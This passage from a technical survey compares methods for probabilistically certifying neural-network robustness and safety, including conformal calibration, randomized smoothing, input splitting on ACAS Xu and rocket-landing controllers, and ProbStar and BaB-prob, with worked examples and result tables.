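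In the shadow example, suppose the two training outputs are (5, 3) and (2, 0). Their hull is the segment between them. A new output of (4, 2.3) lies off the segment, and clipping moves it to (4.15, 2.15), an error of 0.15 in each score. If the calibrated box allows errors of up to 0.2 in each score, the lowest margin over the inflated segment is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, so the pixel is certified.

However, the preprint's labelling algorithm loses this advantage. It projects the inflated hull onto each class separately, which gives [1.8, 5.2] for road and [−0.2, 3.2] for pavement. These intervals overlap, so the algorithm marks the pixel as unknown. Comparing the two classes directly would avoid this with little extra computation, because the lowest difference over the hull occurs at one of the training points. With the current algorithm, the inflated hull improves on the plain box only if it gives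 narrower intervals.

If only the labels matter, one could also calibrate the margins. The nonconformity score would then be the largest scaled drop in any pixel's margin, and the same beta distribution would apply. This would need one number per pixel instead of twelve, and a shadow that lowers all of a pixel's class scores equally would not change its margin.

The clipping step is the hardest to compute. Hashemi and colleagues define the nearest point as the one whose largest deviation in any coordinate is smallest, which makes the search a linear program with about 4,000 weights, one per training output. When they tried Euclidean distance on one of the medical datasets, the computation ran out of memory on a machine with 540 gigabytes. The training outputs already lie in the hull, so clipping leaves them unchanged and they can't be used to set the scaling factors for the clipping error.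 In their test on the 60-layer network, Hashemi and colleagues drew a separate batch of 10,000 samples to set these factors.

### Run times and slack

Hashemi and colleagues tested the hull method on three segmentation networks and the plain box on a fourth, using 200 test images for each. The coverage was 0.999 for the hull method and 0.99 for the box.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Numbers in the output | Calibration samples | Average time |
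|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung Segmentation (chest X-rays) | UNet1 | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 8,000 | 5.6 min (hull) |
| OCTA-500 (retinal scans) | UNet2 | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 8,000 | 9.8 min (hull) |
| CamVid (street scenes) | BiSeNet | 12.5 million | 8,294,400 | 8,000 | 18.3 min (hull) |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | HRNetV2 | 65.9 million | 2,490,368 | 921 | 3.5 min (box) |

These times are for one image and one set of perturbations, since every new image needs its own calibration. Running the method once on all 200 CamVid images takes about 61 hours. The method is therefore suitable for testing a network before use, but much too slow to check each frame from a moving car.

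Hashemi and colleagues ran two deterministic verifiers, NNV and the competition winner α,β-CROWN, on the first three networks, and both ran out of memory. NNV implements the method from *Robustness verification of semantic segmentation neural networks using relaxed reachability*, in which Tran and colleagues extended superset methods to segmentation in 2021.

To measure how loose the hull method is, they ran BiSeNet on a million versions of one CamVid image, each with about 41,000 bright pixels darkened by random amounts. The total width of the sampled score ranges was 53% of the total width of the hull method's intervals.

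Part of this excess is unavoidable. For each coordinate, a new sample has about a 2 in a million chance of falling outside the range of a million earlier samples. Each image has 8.3 million coordinates, so on average about 17 of them fall outside their ranges. A box exactly as wide as the sampled ranges might therefore fail to contain most new outputs.

The miss rate indicates that some of the excess is avoidable. Only about 3 outputs in a million fell outside the intervals, and Hashemi and colleagues consider it promising that the rate was not zero. But choosing the second-highest of 8,000 nonconformity scores should leave about 250 errors in a million outside the calibrated box. The projection probably explains this 80-fold gap, because an output can lie outside the inflated hull but inside every separate interval. On the two-output network, where they tested the inflated hull itself, the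 miss rate was 12 in a million, close to the expected 15.

Using one calibrated error bound for all inputs may also add slack. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) study vehicles that estimate their position from camera or laser data. They also inflate reachable sets by a calibrated error, but calibrate it separately for different regions of the state space because, for example, a camera image may blur at high speed. For a simulated car on a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, this gave much smaller reachable sets than bounds that varied only with time.

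### The comparison with randomized smoothing

The main earlier method for large segmentation networks is randomized smoothing, which Fischer, Baader and Vechev adapted to segmentation in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021). It replaces the network with a smoothed version that runs the original on many copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and gives each pixel its most frequent label.

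Suppose a label occurs with probability at least τ under noise of standard deviation σ. Moving the image by a Euclidean distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case, the label's probability then falls from τ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This is still above one half if

r < σΦ⁻¹(τ)

No perturbation within this radius can change the smoothed label. For σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.95, the radius is 0.41. If no label reaches the threshold τ, the method abstains on that pixel.

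Smoothing also has to handle all the pixels at once, but the union bound requires fewer extra samples here. For each pixel, the user tests whether a fixed probability exceeds τ, and only the test's failure probability has to be divided among the pixels. The number of samples therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of pixels, whereas dividing ε would make it grow in proportion to the number of pixels.

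Hashemi and colleagues compared the plain box with this method and with a 2024 refinement by Anani and colleagues, which can assign uncertain pixels a coarser class. They used the same network, trained on Cityscapes, and perturbations within the radii that smoothing certifies. The last three columns give the percentage of pixels each method left undecided.

| Noise σ | Threshold τ | Radius r | Smoothing | Refined smoothing | Calibrated box |
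|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.169 | 7 | 5 | 0.064 |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.223 | 14 | 10 | 0.068 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.337 | 26 | 15 | 0.071 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.411 | 12 | 9 | 0.073 |
| 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.543 | 22 | 18 | 0.073 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.822 | 39 | 28 | 0.076 |

The box left about a hundred times fewer pixels undecided than smoothing did, but the two results are not directly comparable. Smoothing covers every perturbation within the radius, including the worst one, whereas the box covers 99% of perturbations drawn uniformly from the same ball. In so many dimensions, these random perturbations are almost invisible.

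A Cityscapes image has 1,024 × 2,048 pixels with three colour values each, or about 6.3 million values. A random perturbation of length 0.822, spread over all of them, typically changes each by 0.822/√6,300,000 ≈ 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than a tenth of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image. Rounding the perturbed image to 8 bits would restore the original about 99 times out of 100. The smoothing noise in the same row of the table changes each value about 1,500 times as much.

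The box was therefore tested on images that hardly differ from the original, while smoothing labeled very noisy ones. The box's share of undecided pixels also rises only from 0.064% to 0.076% as the radius grows nearly fivefold, so something other than the perturbation probably accounts for most of these pixels.

The box does have one advantage over smoothing, which VeriVITAL points out. Its guarantee applies to the original network, while smoothing certifies only the smoothed version, so a user who wants smoothing's protection has to run the network many times on every image. Slides from ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, describe these repeated runs as an obstacle to real-life deployment.

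### Random perturbations described as adversarial

The preprint calls the perturbed images adversarial examples and defines a pixel as robust if its label stays the same for all of them. The calibrated sets guarantee only that, when the perturbation is random, all the pixels marked robust simultaneously keep their labels with probability at least 0.999. "Adversarial" therefore describes the set of allowed perturbations, not how a perturbation is chosen from it.

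This is a serious limitation in the darkening experiment, where an allowed perturbation darkens each colour value of 41,472 pixels separately. If the 124,416 darkening amounts are independent and uniform, their average lies within half a percentage point of the middle of the allowed range in practically every sample. An image in which all these pixels are as dark as allowed would practically never appear among 8,000 samples, or even billions. An attacker could choose such an image, and a cloud could produce one by darkening the whole scene at once.

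Actual attacks search for the worst perturbation. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* describes a 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues that follows the network's gradient to change the labels of many pixels at once. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) evaluates a range of segmentation networks under such attacks and finds that some accepted observations about model size and robustness in image classifiers do not hold for segmentation.

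In the hull method, the calibration samples have to come from the assumed distribution, but the training samples may come from anywhere, so an engineer could add the outputs of successful attacks to the hull. The surrogate output set would then account for those failures, but it would still guarantee nothing about attacks that nobody had tried. When Liu and colleagues estimated the reachable set of a robot arm, deliberately chosen samples improved the estimate for a given budget, but the sample size still grew rapidly with dimension.

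In 2026, the Vanderbilt group added conformal calibration to its verification software. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present it in *NNV3* as a complement to sound analysis for problems where deterministic verification is intractable. According to VeriVITAL's *NNV 3.0 Summary*, the user has to specify the sampling distribution as well as the set of perturbations. Choosing the distribution deserves as much care as choosing ε, because darkening pixels independently and casting a single shadow can allow the same set of images but lead to very different certificates.

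### A worst-case bound on the number of changed pixels

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach that does cover perturbations chosen by an attacker. As the ANITI slides explain, suppose the network is K-Lipschitz, meaning that a perturbation of length r changes the whole list of scores by a length of at most Kr. This limits the total change an attacker can make to the scores, and changing each pixel's label uses up a certain amount of it. Finding the worst attack within this limit is a knapsack problem, the standard problem of packing the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit.

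To change the label of a pixel with margin M, the attacker must move its scores by a length of at least M/√2, which is a squared length of at least M²/2. The squared lengths for all pixels can sum to at most (Kr)². For K = 1 and r = 0.25, this limit is 0.0625, and changing a pixel with a margin of 0.05 uses at least 0.00125 of it. The attacker can therefore change at most 50 such pixels.

This bound needs no samples and no assumption about the distribution. It also avoids the union bound, because all the pixels share one budget. But the budget grows with the square of K, so at K = 10 the same perturbation could change up to 5,000 of these pixels. The approach is useful only for networks with a small, known Lipschitz constant, whereas conformal calibration works for any network one can run.

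## Splitting the input space for collision avoidance and rocket landing

Enclosing the image of a likely input region E gives an ε-cover without samples, but the Gaussian ball example showed how much a poor choice of E can weaken the safety bound. Verifiers that split the input space avoid choosing E in advance. They divide the space into boxes, try to prove each box safe with a superset method, and take E to be the union of the boxes proved safe.

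### Adding up safe boxes

Let B₁, ..., B_N be boxes that overlap at most on their faces, and suppose that the image of each Bᵢ is contained in a set Gᵢ that lies inside the safe set. Let L be the sum of the boxes' probabilities and C the union of the sets Gᵢ.

If the input has a density, the shared faces have probability zero, so X falls in one of the boxes with probability L. As with a single region E, this makes C an ε-cover with ε = 1 − L, and there is no δ. Since C lies inside the safe set, r̂(C) ≥ 0. The ε-cover bound gives r̄(1 − L) ≥ 0, so the output is safe with probability at least L.

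A superset method can also prove that every output from a box is unsafe. If such boxes have total probability M, the safe probability is at most U = 1 − M, and no ε-cover with ε below M can certify the network. The remaining boxes, which have total probability U − L, have not been proved safe or unsafe.

The two-neuron network with the safe set y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1.9, which no superset of the output set can certify, shows how this works. Take the parts of the diamond that lie in these six boxes:

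- [0, 1.9] × [−1, 0]
- [0, 1] × [0, 0.9]
- [1, 1.18] × [0, 0.72]
- [1.18, 1.36] × [0, 0.54]
- [1.36, 1.54] × [0, 0.36]
- [1.54, 1.72] × [0, 0.18]

Interval arithmetic is enough to show that y₁ + y₂ never exceeds 1.9 in any of the boxes. Together the boxes contain the input with probability 0.907, which is enough to certify the network at ε = 0.1. The true safe probability is 0.949. Most of the difference comes from the gaps between the last four boxes, which form a staircase under a diagonal boundary.

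The same partition works for every tolerance ε. Suppose the superset method gives a lower bound on the safety level over each box. If one discards the boxes with the lowest bounds until their total probability reaches ε, the lowest bound among the remaining boxes is a lower bound on r̄(ε).

C need not be convex. This matters for the two applications below because their rules require at least one of a set of conditions to hold, so the safe set is a union of half-spaces. The outputs from one box can satisfy the first condition and those from its neighbour the second, but a convex set covering both might extend outside the safe set.

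### Cutting where the answer changes

Splitting every box equally wastes effort on regions that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe. The probabilistic-hull method that Li and colleagues published in April 2026 (a different group from the one behind DeepPAC) uses samples to decide where to cut. It assumes Gaussian inputs. If the inputs are independent with means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, the box [a₁, b₁] × ... × [a_d, b_d] has probability

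P(box) = ∏ᵢ ½ [ erf((bᵢ − μᵢ)/(√2 σᵢ)) − erf((aᵢ − μᵢ)/(√2 σᵢ)) ]

where erf is the error function, which standard software computes. With two standard Gaussian inputs, for example, the box [−1, 1] × [0, 2] has probability 0.683 × 0.477 ≈ 0.326. For correlated inputs, a linear change of coordinates makes them independent, and the boxes become slanted in the original coordinates.

The search starts from one bounded box that contains almost all the probability, for instance more than 99.999%, and repeats these steps:

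1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Draw points in it, some from the Gaussian and some uniformly, and run the network on them. The Gaussian points show where the probability is, and the uniform ones reach the edges of the box.
3. If both safe and unsafe outputs occur, the safety boundary passes through the box. Keep mainly the points whose outputs lie close to the boundary. The chance of keeping a point falls exponentially with its rank in distance.
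4. Fit a regression tree to the points. This is a standard model that predicts a number, here from the inputs, by repeatedly splitting the data at some value of one coordinate. Each split cuts the box in two, and a tree of depth 5 gives up to 32 smaller boxes.
5. Bound the outputs of each small box with CROWN. Mark the box as safe or unsafe if the bounds prove it, and otherwise return it to the undecided list.

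An ordinary regression tree chooses the cut that leaves the least variation on the two sides. Li and colleagues divide this variation by L^α, where L is the spread of the points along the cut direction, and choose the cut with the lowest score. This slightly favours cuts across long sides, which helps because very elongated boxes give loose bounds. They set α = 0.05, so a side ten times as long lowers a cut's score by only about 11%.

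The samples affect only where the cuts go. An unlucky draw wastes time but cannot make a bound wrong, because CROWN still has to verify every box. PT-LiRPA, by contrast, uses samples to compute the bounds themselves. With input splitting, the bounds also stay valid if one tries several settings and keeps the best result, whereas a method with a failure probability δ has to account for every attempt.

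In the experiments, the program discards boxes whose probability falls below a threshold. A discarded box adds nothing to L and subtracts nothing from U, so its probability counts as undecided, as does the probability outside the starting box. This can widen the range between L and U, but the bounds remain valid.

In theory, the algorithm runs until the total undecided probability is below a chosen value. The experiments instead stop once no single undecided box exceeds the threshold, however many remain, so the threshold does not limit the total.

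### Collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It uses 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 units and five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. Property 2, a standard test for these networks, restricts the score for "clear of conflict", the advice that no manoeuvre is needed.

Li and colleagues tested nine of the networks with a threshold of 10⁻⁵. They compared their method with ProbStar (Tran, Choi and colleagues, *StarV*), which splits the inputs into the regions where the network is affine. The table shows four of the nine results.

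| Network | Safe probability, Li and colleagues | Time | Safe probability, ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.985 to 1.000 | 47 s | 0.934 to 0.997 | 316 s |
| 2-9 | 0.954 to 1.000 | 249 s | 0.880 to 1.000 | 747 s |
| 3-1 | 0.923 to 0.972 | 190 s | 0.914 to 0.970 | 274 s |
| 4-7 | 0.913 to 0.979 | 382 s | 0.879 to 0.979 | 436 s |

Certification depends on the lower end of the range, which was higher for the new method on all nine networks. At ε = 0.1 the new method certifies all nine, while ProbStar certifies five. At ε = 0.05 the new method certifies four and ProbStar certifies one. ProbStar had the lower upper end on eight networks, so it was slightly better at finding unsafe regions. Both ranges are valid, so their intersection is too. For network 1-6, the intersection puts the safe probability between 0.985 and 0.997, which proves the network safe at ε = 0.02 and rules out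 a certificate at ε = 0.002. Network 3-1 is unsafe with probability at least 3%.

The times favour the new method partly because it ran on a graphics processor and ProbStar ran on ordinary processor cores. Without parallel computing, the new method took 124 seconds on network 1-6 and ProbStar took 2,840, so the advantage doesn't depend on the hardware. However, Li and colleagues chose their settings by testing 250 combinations on this network and property, and the 47 seconds don't include that search. The other eight networks, which used the same settings, took between 81 and 386 seconds.

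The second baseline, a simple branch and bound that always halves the longest side, did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. Li and colleagues attribute this baseline to *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024). But the version that performed best in that paper chooses its cuts more carefully, so these timeouts are little evidence of how that version would perform.

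On nine further networks with tanh units, trained to imitate the ACAS Xu ones, the simple branch and bound left between 1.6% and 23% undecided within half an hour. The new method left between 1.4% and 7.8% and always finished before the time limit. ProbStar cannot handle tanh. Li and colleagues say that their method treats the network as a black box, but this is true only of the sampling, because CROWN needs the network's weights.

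### Rocket landing

The second application is a controller that lands a simulated rocket on a platform at sea. It has nine inputs, including position, speed, tilt and the previous control actions, and five layers of 20 units. Under the first property, if the rocket leans between 6 and 20 degrees to one side and is still turning that way, the controller must correct the tilt with either the main engine's angle or the side thrusters. The second property is the same requirement for a lean to the other side.

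| Network and property | Undecided, Li and colleagues | Time | Undecided, ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first | 0.65 | 34 s | 0.72 | 141 s |
| 0, second | 0.27 | 24 s | 0.83 | 225 s |
| 1, first | 0.23 | 19 s | 0.55 | 225 s |
| 1, second | 0.08 | 13 s | 0.36 | 117 s |

In the first row, the lower bound L can be at most 0.35, whatever the true safe probability. It therefore cannot certify safety at any tolerance below 0.65, which makes it useless in practice. Only the last row comes close to the usual tolerances.

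The range is wide partly because the threshold was 10⁻³, a hundred times coarser than for ACAS Xu. With 0.65 undecided, at least 650 boxes remained when the program stopped. A lower threshold would have narrowed the range but taken longer. Network size isn't the obstacle, since these networks have a third as many units as the ACAS Xu ones.

### What each extra input costs

The number of inputs limits all methods that cut the input space into boxes. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a d-dimensional cube and each side is cut into m equal parts. A flat boundary then crosses on the order of m^(d−1) of the small boxes. These boxes are undecided, and they contain roughly 1/m of the probability. Halving that share requires doubling m, which multiplies the number of boundary boxes by 2^(d−1). This factor is 2 for two inputs, 16 for five and 256 for nine. Cutting only near the boundary avoids splitting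 the rest of the space, but the number of boundary boxes still grows by the same factor.

If every cut halves a box's probability, a box falls below the 10⁻³ threshold after ten cuts. With nine inputs, that is about one cut per side. For ACAS Xu, where the threshold is 10⁻⁵, it takes about 17 cuts, or three per side. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, 17 cuts would leave at least 767 pixels uncut in every box.

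Choosing the direction of each cut well can greatly reduce the undecided probability. When Li and colleagues always cut the longest side, an average of 92% of the probability stayed undecided on the rocket lander, compared with about 25% under the tree's rule. For ACAS Xu, the average fell from 6.5% to 3.4%. If the boundary depends mainly on two or three of the rocket lander's nine inputs, cuts across the others achieve little, and the tree can learn this from the samples. Changing the mix of Gaussian and uniform samples had much less effect.

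Li and colleagues also tested a schedule that starts with longest-side cuts and later switches to the tree's rule. A late switch worked best for ACAS Xu, while the rocket lander needed the tree's rule from the start. They attribute the difference to the geometry of high-dimensional boxes, but the rocket lander results suggest a simpler explanation, that the switch never happened in some tests. Three different switching points gave exactly the same result as never switching. The switch apparently happens once the decided boxes reach a given total probability, which was at least 25% in these three tests, and longest-side cuts decided only 8%.

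### Other distributions and fairness

The method of Boetius and colleagues also splits the most probable undecided box first and checks the pieces with CROWN. It considers a cut along each input and uses interval arithmetic to estimate which would tighten the bounds most. It accepts any distribution for which the probability of a box can be computed, including mixtures and Bayesian networks (models that build a joint distribution from simpler conditional ones). It also handles unbounded inputs without a starting box, splitting them at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the outermost piece is too improbable to matter.

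Boetius and colleagues prove that L and U converge to the true probability, provided that the safety level has zero probability of being exactly zero. Without this condition, the bounds on the safety level over a flat piece of the network might approach zero forever without determining the level's sign. Like most superset methods, theirs does not account for rounding errors.

They bounded the probability of violating property 2 on three ACAS Xu networks, with uniform instead of Gaussian inputs. On a desktop computer without a graphics processor, the range for network 4-3 narrowed as follows:

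- 0.17% to 2.92% after 10 seconds
- 0.61% to 2.26% after one minute
- 1.12% to 1.75% after one hour

An exact method needed almost nine hours to find the true value, 1.43%. A sampling-based method took 65 seconds to give an upper bound of 3.61% with 99.9% confidence. Splitting took ten seconds to give a tighter bound that holds with certainty.

From one minute to one hour, the range became 2.6 times narrower. This is close to the estimate from the cube. With five inputs, 60 times as many boxes should narrow the range by a factor of 60^(1/4), or about 2.8. The range for network 5-8 also narrowed by a factor of 2.6, but the range for network 4-9 narrowed by a factor of more than 7, so the estimate is rough. With nine inputs, the same extra time would narrow the range by a factor of about 1.7.

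The method can also compare several probabilities. One fairness criterion, for example, requires a network to approve applicants from a disadvantaged group at least 0.8 times as often as applicants from an advantaged one. Boetius and colleagues tested this on networks that predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. With up to seven inputs, verification took less than half an hour. With eight, which have 2.4 billion possible combinations of values, it exceeded the one-hour limit. For four inputs, they enlarged the network from 10 units to as many as 10,000 in a single layer, and the running time hardly changed. The larger networks were no more accurate, though, and their decision boundaries may have been no more complicated.

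### Splitting on neurons

Splitting on the sign of x₂, the second unit's weighted sum, avoids the staircase in the two-neuron example because the network is affine on each half of the diamond. The unsafe inputs form a strip along the edge of the upper half and a small triangle in the corner of the lower half. As in the earlier calculation, their areas give the exact safe probability, 0.949, while any finite number of boxes gives a looser bound.

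ProbStar takes this approach for whole networks. Tran's slides *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (2025) define a ProbStar by a centre c, a matrix V, linear constraints Cα ≤ d and a Gaussian distribution for α. It contains the points c + Vα for which α satisfies the constraints, and its probability is P(Cα ≤ d). A layer's weighted sums change only c and V. When a ReLU's input can be positive or negative, the ProbStar splits in two, and each part gains one constraint. After the last layer, each ProbStar is the exact image of one affine piece, and adding the condition for a safety violation as another constraint gives the probability of a violation.

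Following every piece gives the exact answer, but each unstable unit can double the number of pieces. Tran and colleagues therefore also offer an approximate version that drops pieces of low probability. The comparisons above use this version, with the same thresholds as Li and colleagues' method. ProbStar requires piecewise linear activations and a truncated Gaussian input. A box's probability is a product of one-dimensional terms, but a general polytope's has no such formula, so each piece takes more computation. The largest networks in these comparisons are those of ACAS Xu, with 300 units.

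*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) combines splits on neurons with linear bounds, so it doesn't have to follow every piece to the end. Without any splits, it computes the probability that a linear lower bound on the safety level is positive, as PROVEN does. If the result is inconclusive, it splits on the sign of an unstable neuron, computes tighter linear bounds for both cases and adds the two probabilities. It then continues with the case whose probability is least certain.

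The order of the splits matters. In the first layer, a unit's weighted sum is an affine function of the input, so splitting on its sign divides the inputs exactly. In deeper layers, the sum is only known to lie between two affine functions, and where these have different signs, they don't determine the sign of the sum. So one version of BaB-prob finishes splitting on the units in each layer before moving on to the next, which worked best for fully connected networks. For convolutional networks, a rule that also estimates how much each split would tighten the bound did better.

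Wang and Tsiotras asked whether the output is safe with probability at least 0.95, and gave each method two minutes per problem. The table shows how often each method reached an answer on problems adapted from VNN-COMP 2025. The last column shows the better of the two BaB-prob versions.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | Boetius and colleagues | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% |
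| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| SafeNLP (text classification) | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| ReLUSplitter, MNIST networks | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

Splitting the input space into boxes works better on the two benchmarks with four or five inputs, and splitting on neurons works better on those with 30 or more inputs. The largest fully connected networks had ten layers of 1,024 units. On the MNIST version, BaB-prob answered 57% of the problems, while the other two methods answered 7%.

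But the noise in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments was very weak. For MNIST, Wang and Tsiotras chose noise that keeps 99.7% of the noisy images within a distance of 0.02 from the original image. If that distance is Euclidean and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.0007, less than a fifth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

BaB-prob also gives up certainty in practice. In theory it needs no samples, but the probability of a polytope in hundreds of dimensions takes a long time to compute. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimate each probability from 100,000 random inputs, so the answer again has some chance δ of being wrong. This chance was below 10⁻⁴ for more than 99.5% of the problems BaB-prob solved. But one could also run the network on 100,000 random inputs and count the unsafe outputs. At similar confidence, this would show whether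 the true probability is above or below 0.95, unless it is within about 0.3 percentage points of 0.95. Wang and Tsiotras used a sampling tool to get the reference answers for their smallest networks.

### The whole distribution at once

The methods so far bound the probability of one safe set. Kofnov and colleagues, whose exact calculation for ReLU networks appeared with the two-neuron example, also bound the output's whole distribution function. Applied to the safety level, this function is F(r) = P(s(Y) ≤ r). Suppose one has a lower curve F₋ and an upper curve F₊ with F₋(r) ≤ F(r) ≤ F₊(r) for every r. Both give information about r̄(ε):

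- If F₊(r) ≤ ε, the safety level is below r with probability at most ε, so r ≤ r̄(ε).
- If F₋(r) > ε, the safety level is at or below r with probability greater than ε, so r̄(ε) ≤ r.

One pair of curves thus brackets r̄(ε) for every tolerance.

Kofnov and colleagues construct the curves for a network with tanh or other smooth units by building two ReLU networks, one never below the original and one never above it. They also replace the input density with simple functions just above and just below it, and integrate these over the pieces on which the ReLU networks are affine. The curves converge to the true distribution function as the approximations get finer. The input must lie in a bounded box and have a piecewise continuous density, so Gaussian noise must be truncated.

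The number of affine pieces again grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the experiments had at most three random inputs. The largest network of reported size has layers of 32, 16 and 8 units and predicts the progress of diabetes, with noise in one input. For this network, the two curves were 0.013 apart on average. Even if the whole gap came from error in the upper curve, its bound for ε = 0.05 would be as high as the true level for ε = 0.037. The worst average gap was 0.076, on a dataset of wines, and curves that far apart may give no useful bound at ε = 0.05.

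Kofnov and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 million samples. For the diabetes network, the simulated distribution function lay outside the guaranteed bounds at about 7 of the 20 points they checked. This happens mainly where the function is almost flat, because the bounds there are narrower than the simulation's random error.

The table lists what each method assumes and the largest cases its developers tried.

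| Method | Pieces | Input distribution | Largest network | Most random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Boxes | Gaussian | 6 layers of 50 units | 9 |
| Boetius and colleagues | Boxes | Any with computable box probabilities | 1 layer of 10,000 units | 8 (7 within an hour) |
| ProbStar | Affine pieces | Truncated Gaussian | 6 layers of 50 units | 9 |
| BaB-prob | Signs of neurons | Any in principle, Gaussian in tests | 10 layers of 1,024 units, and residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 3,072 |
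| Kofnov and colleagues | Affine pieces | Piecewise continuous density on a bounded box | Layers of 32, 16 and 8 units | 3 |
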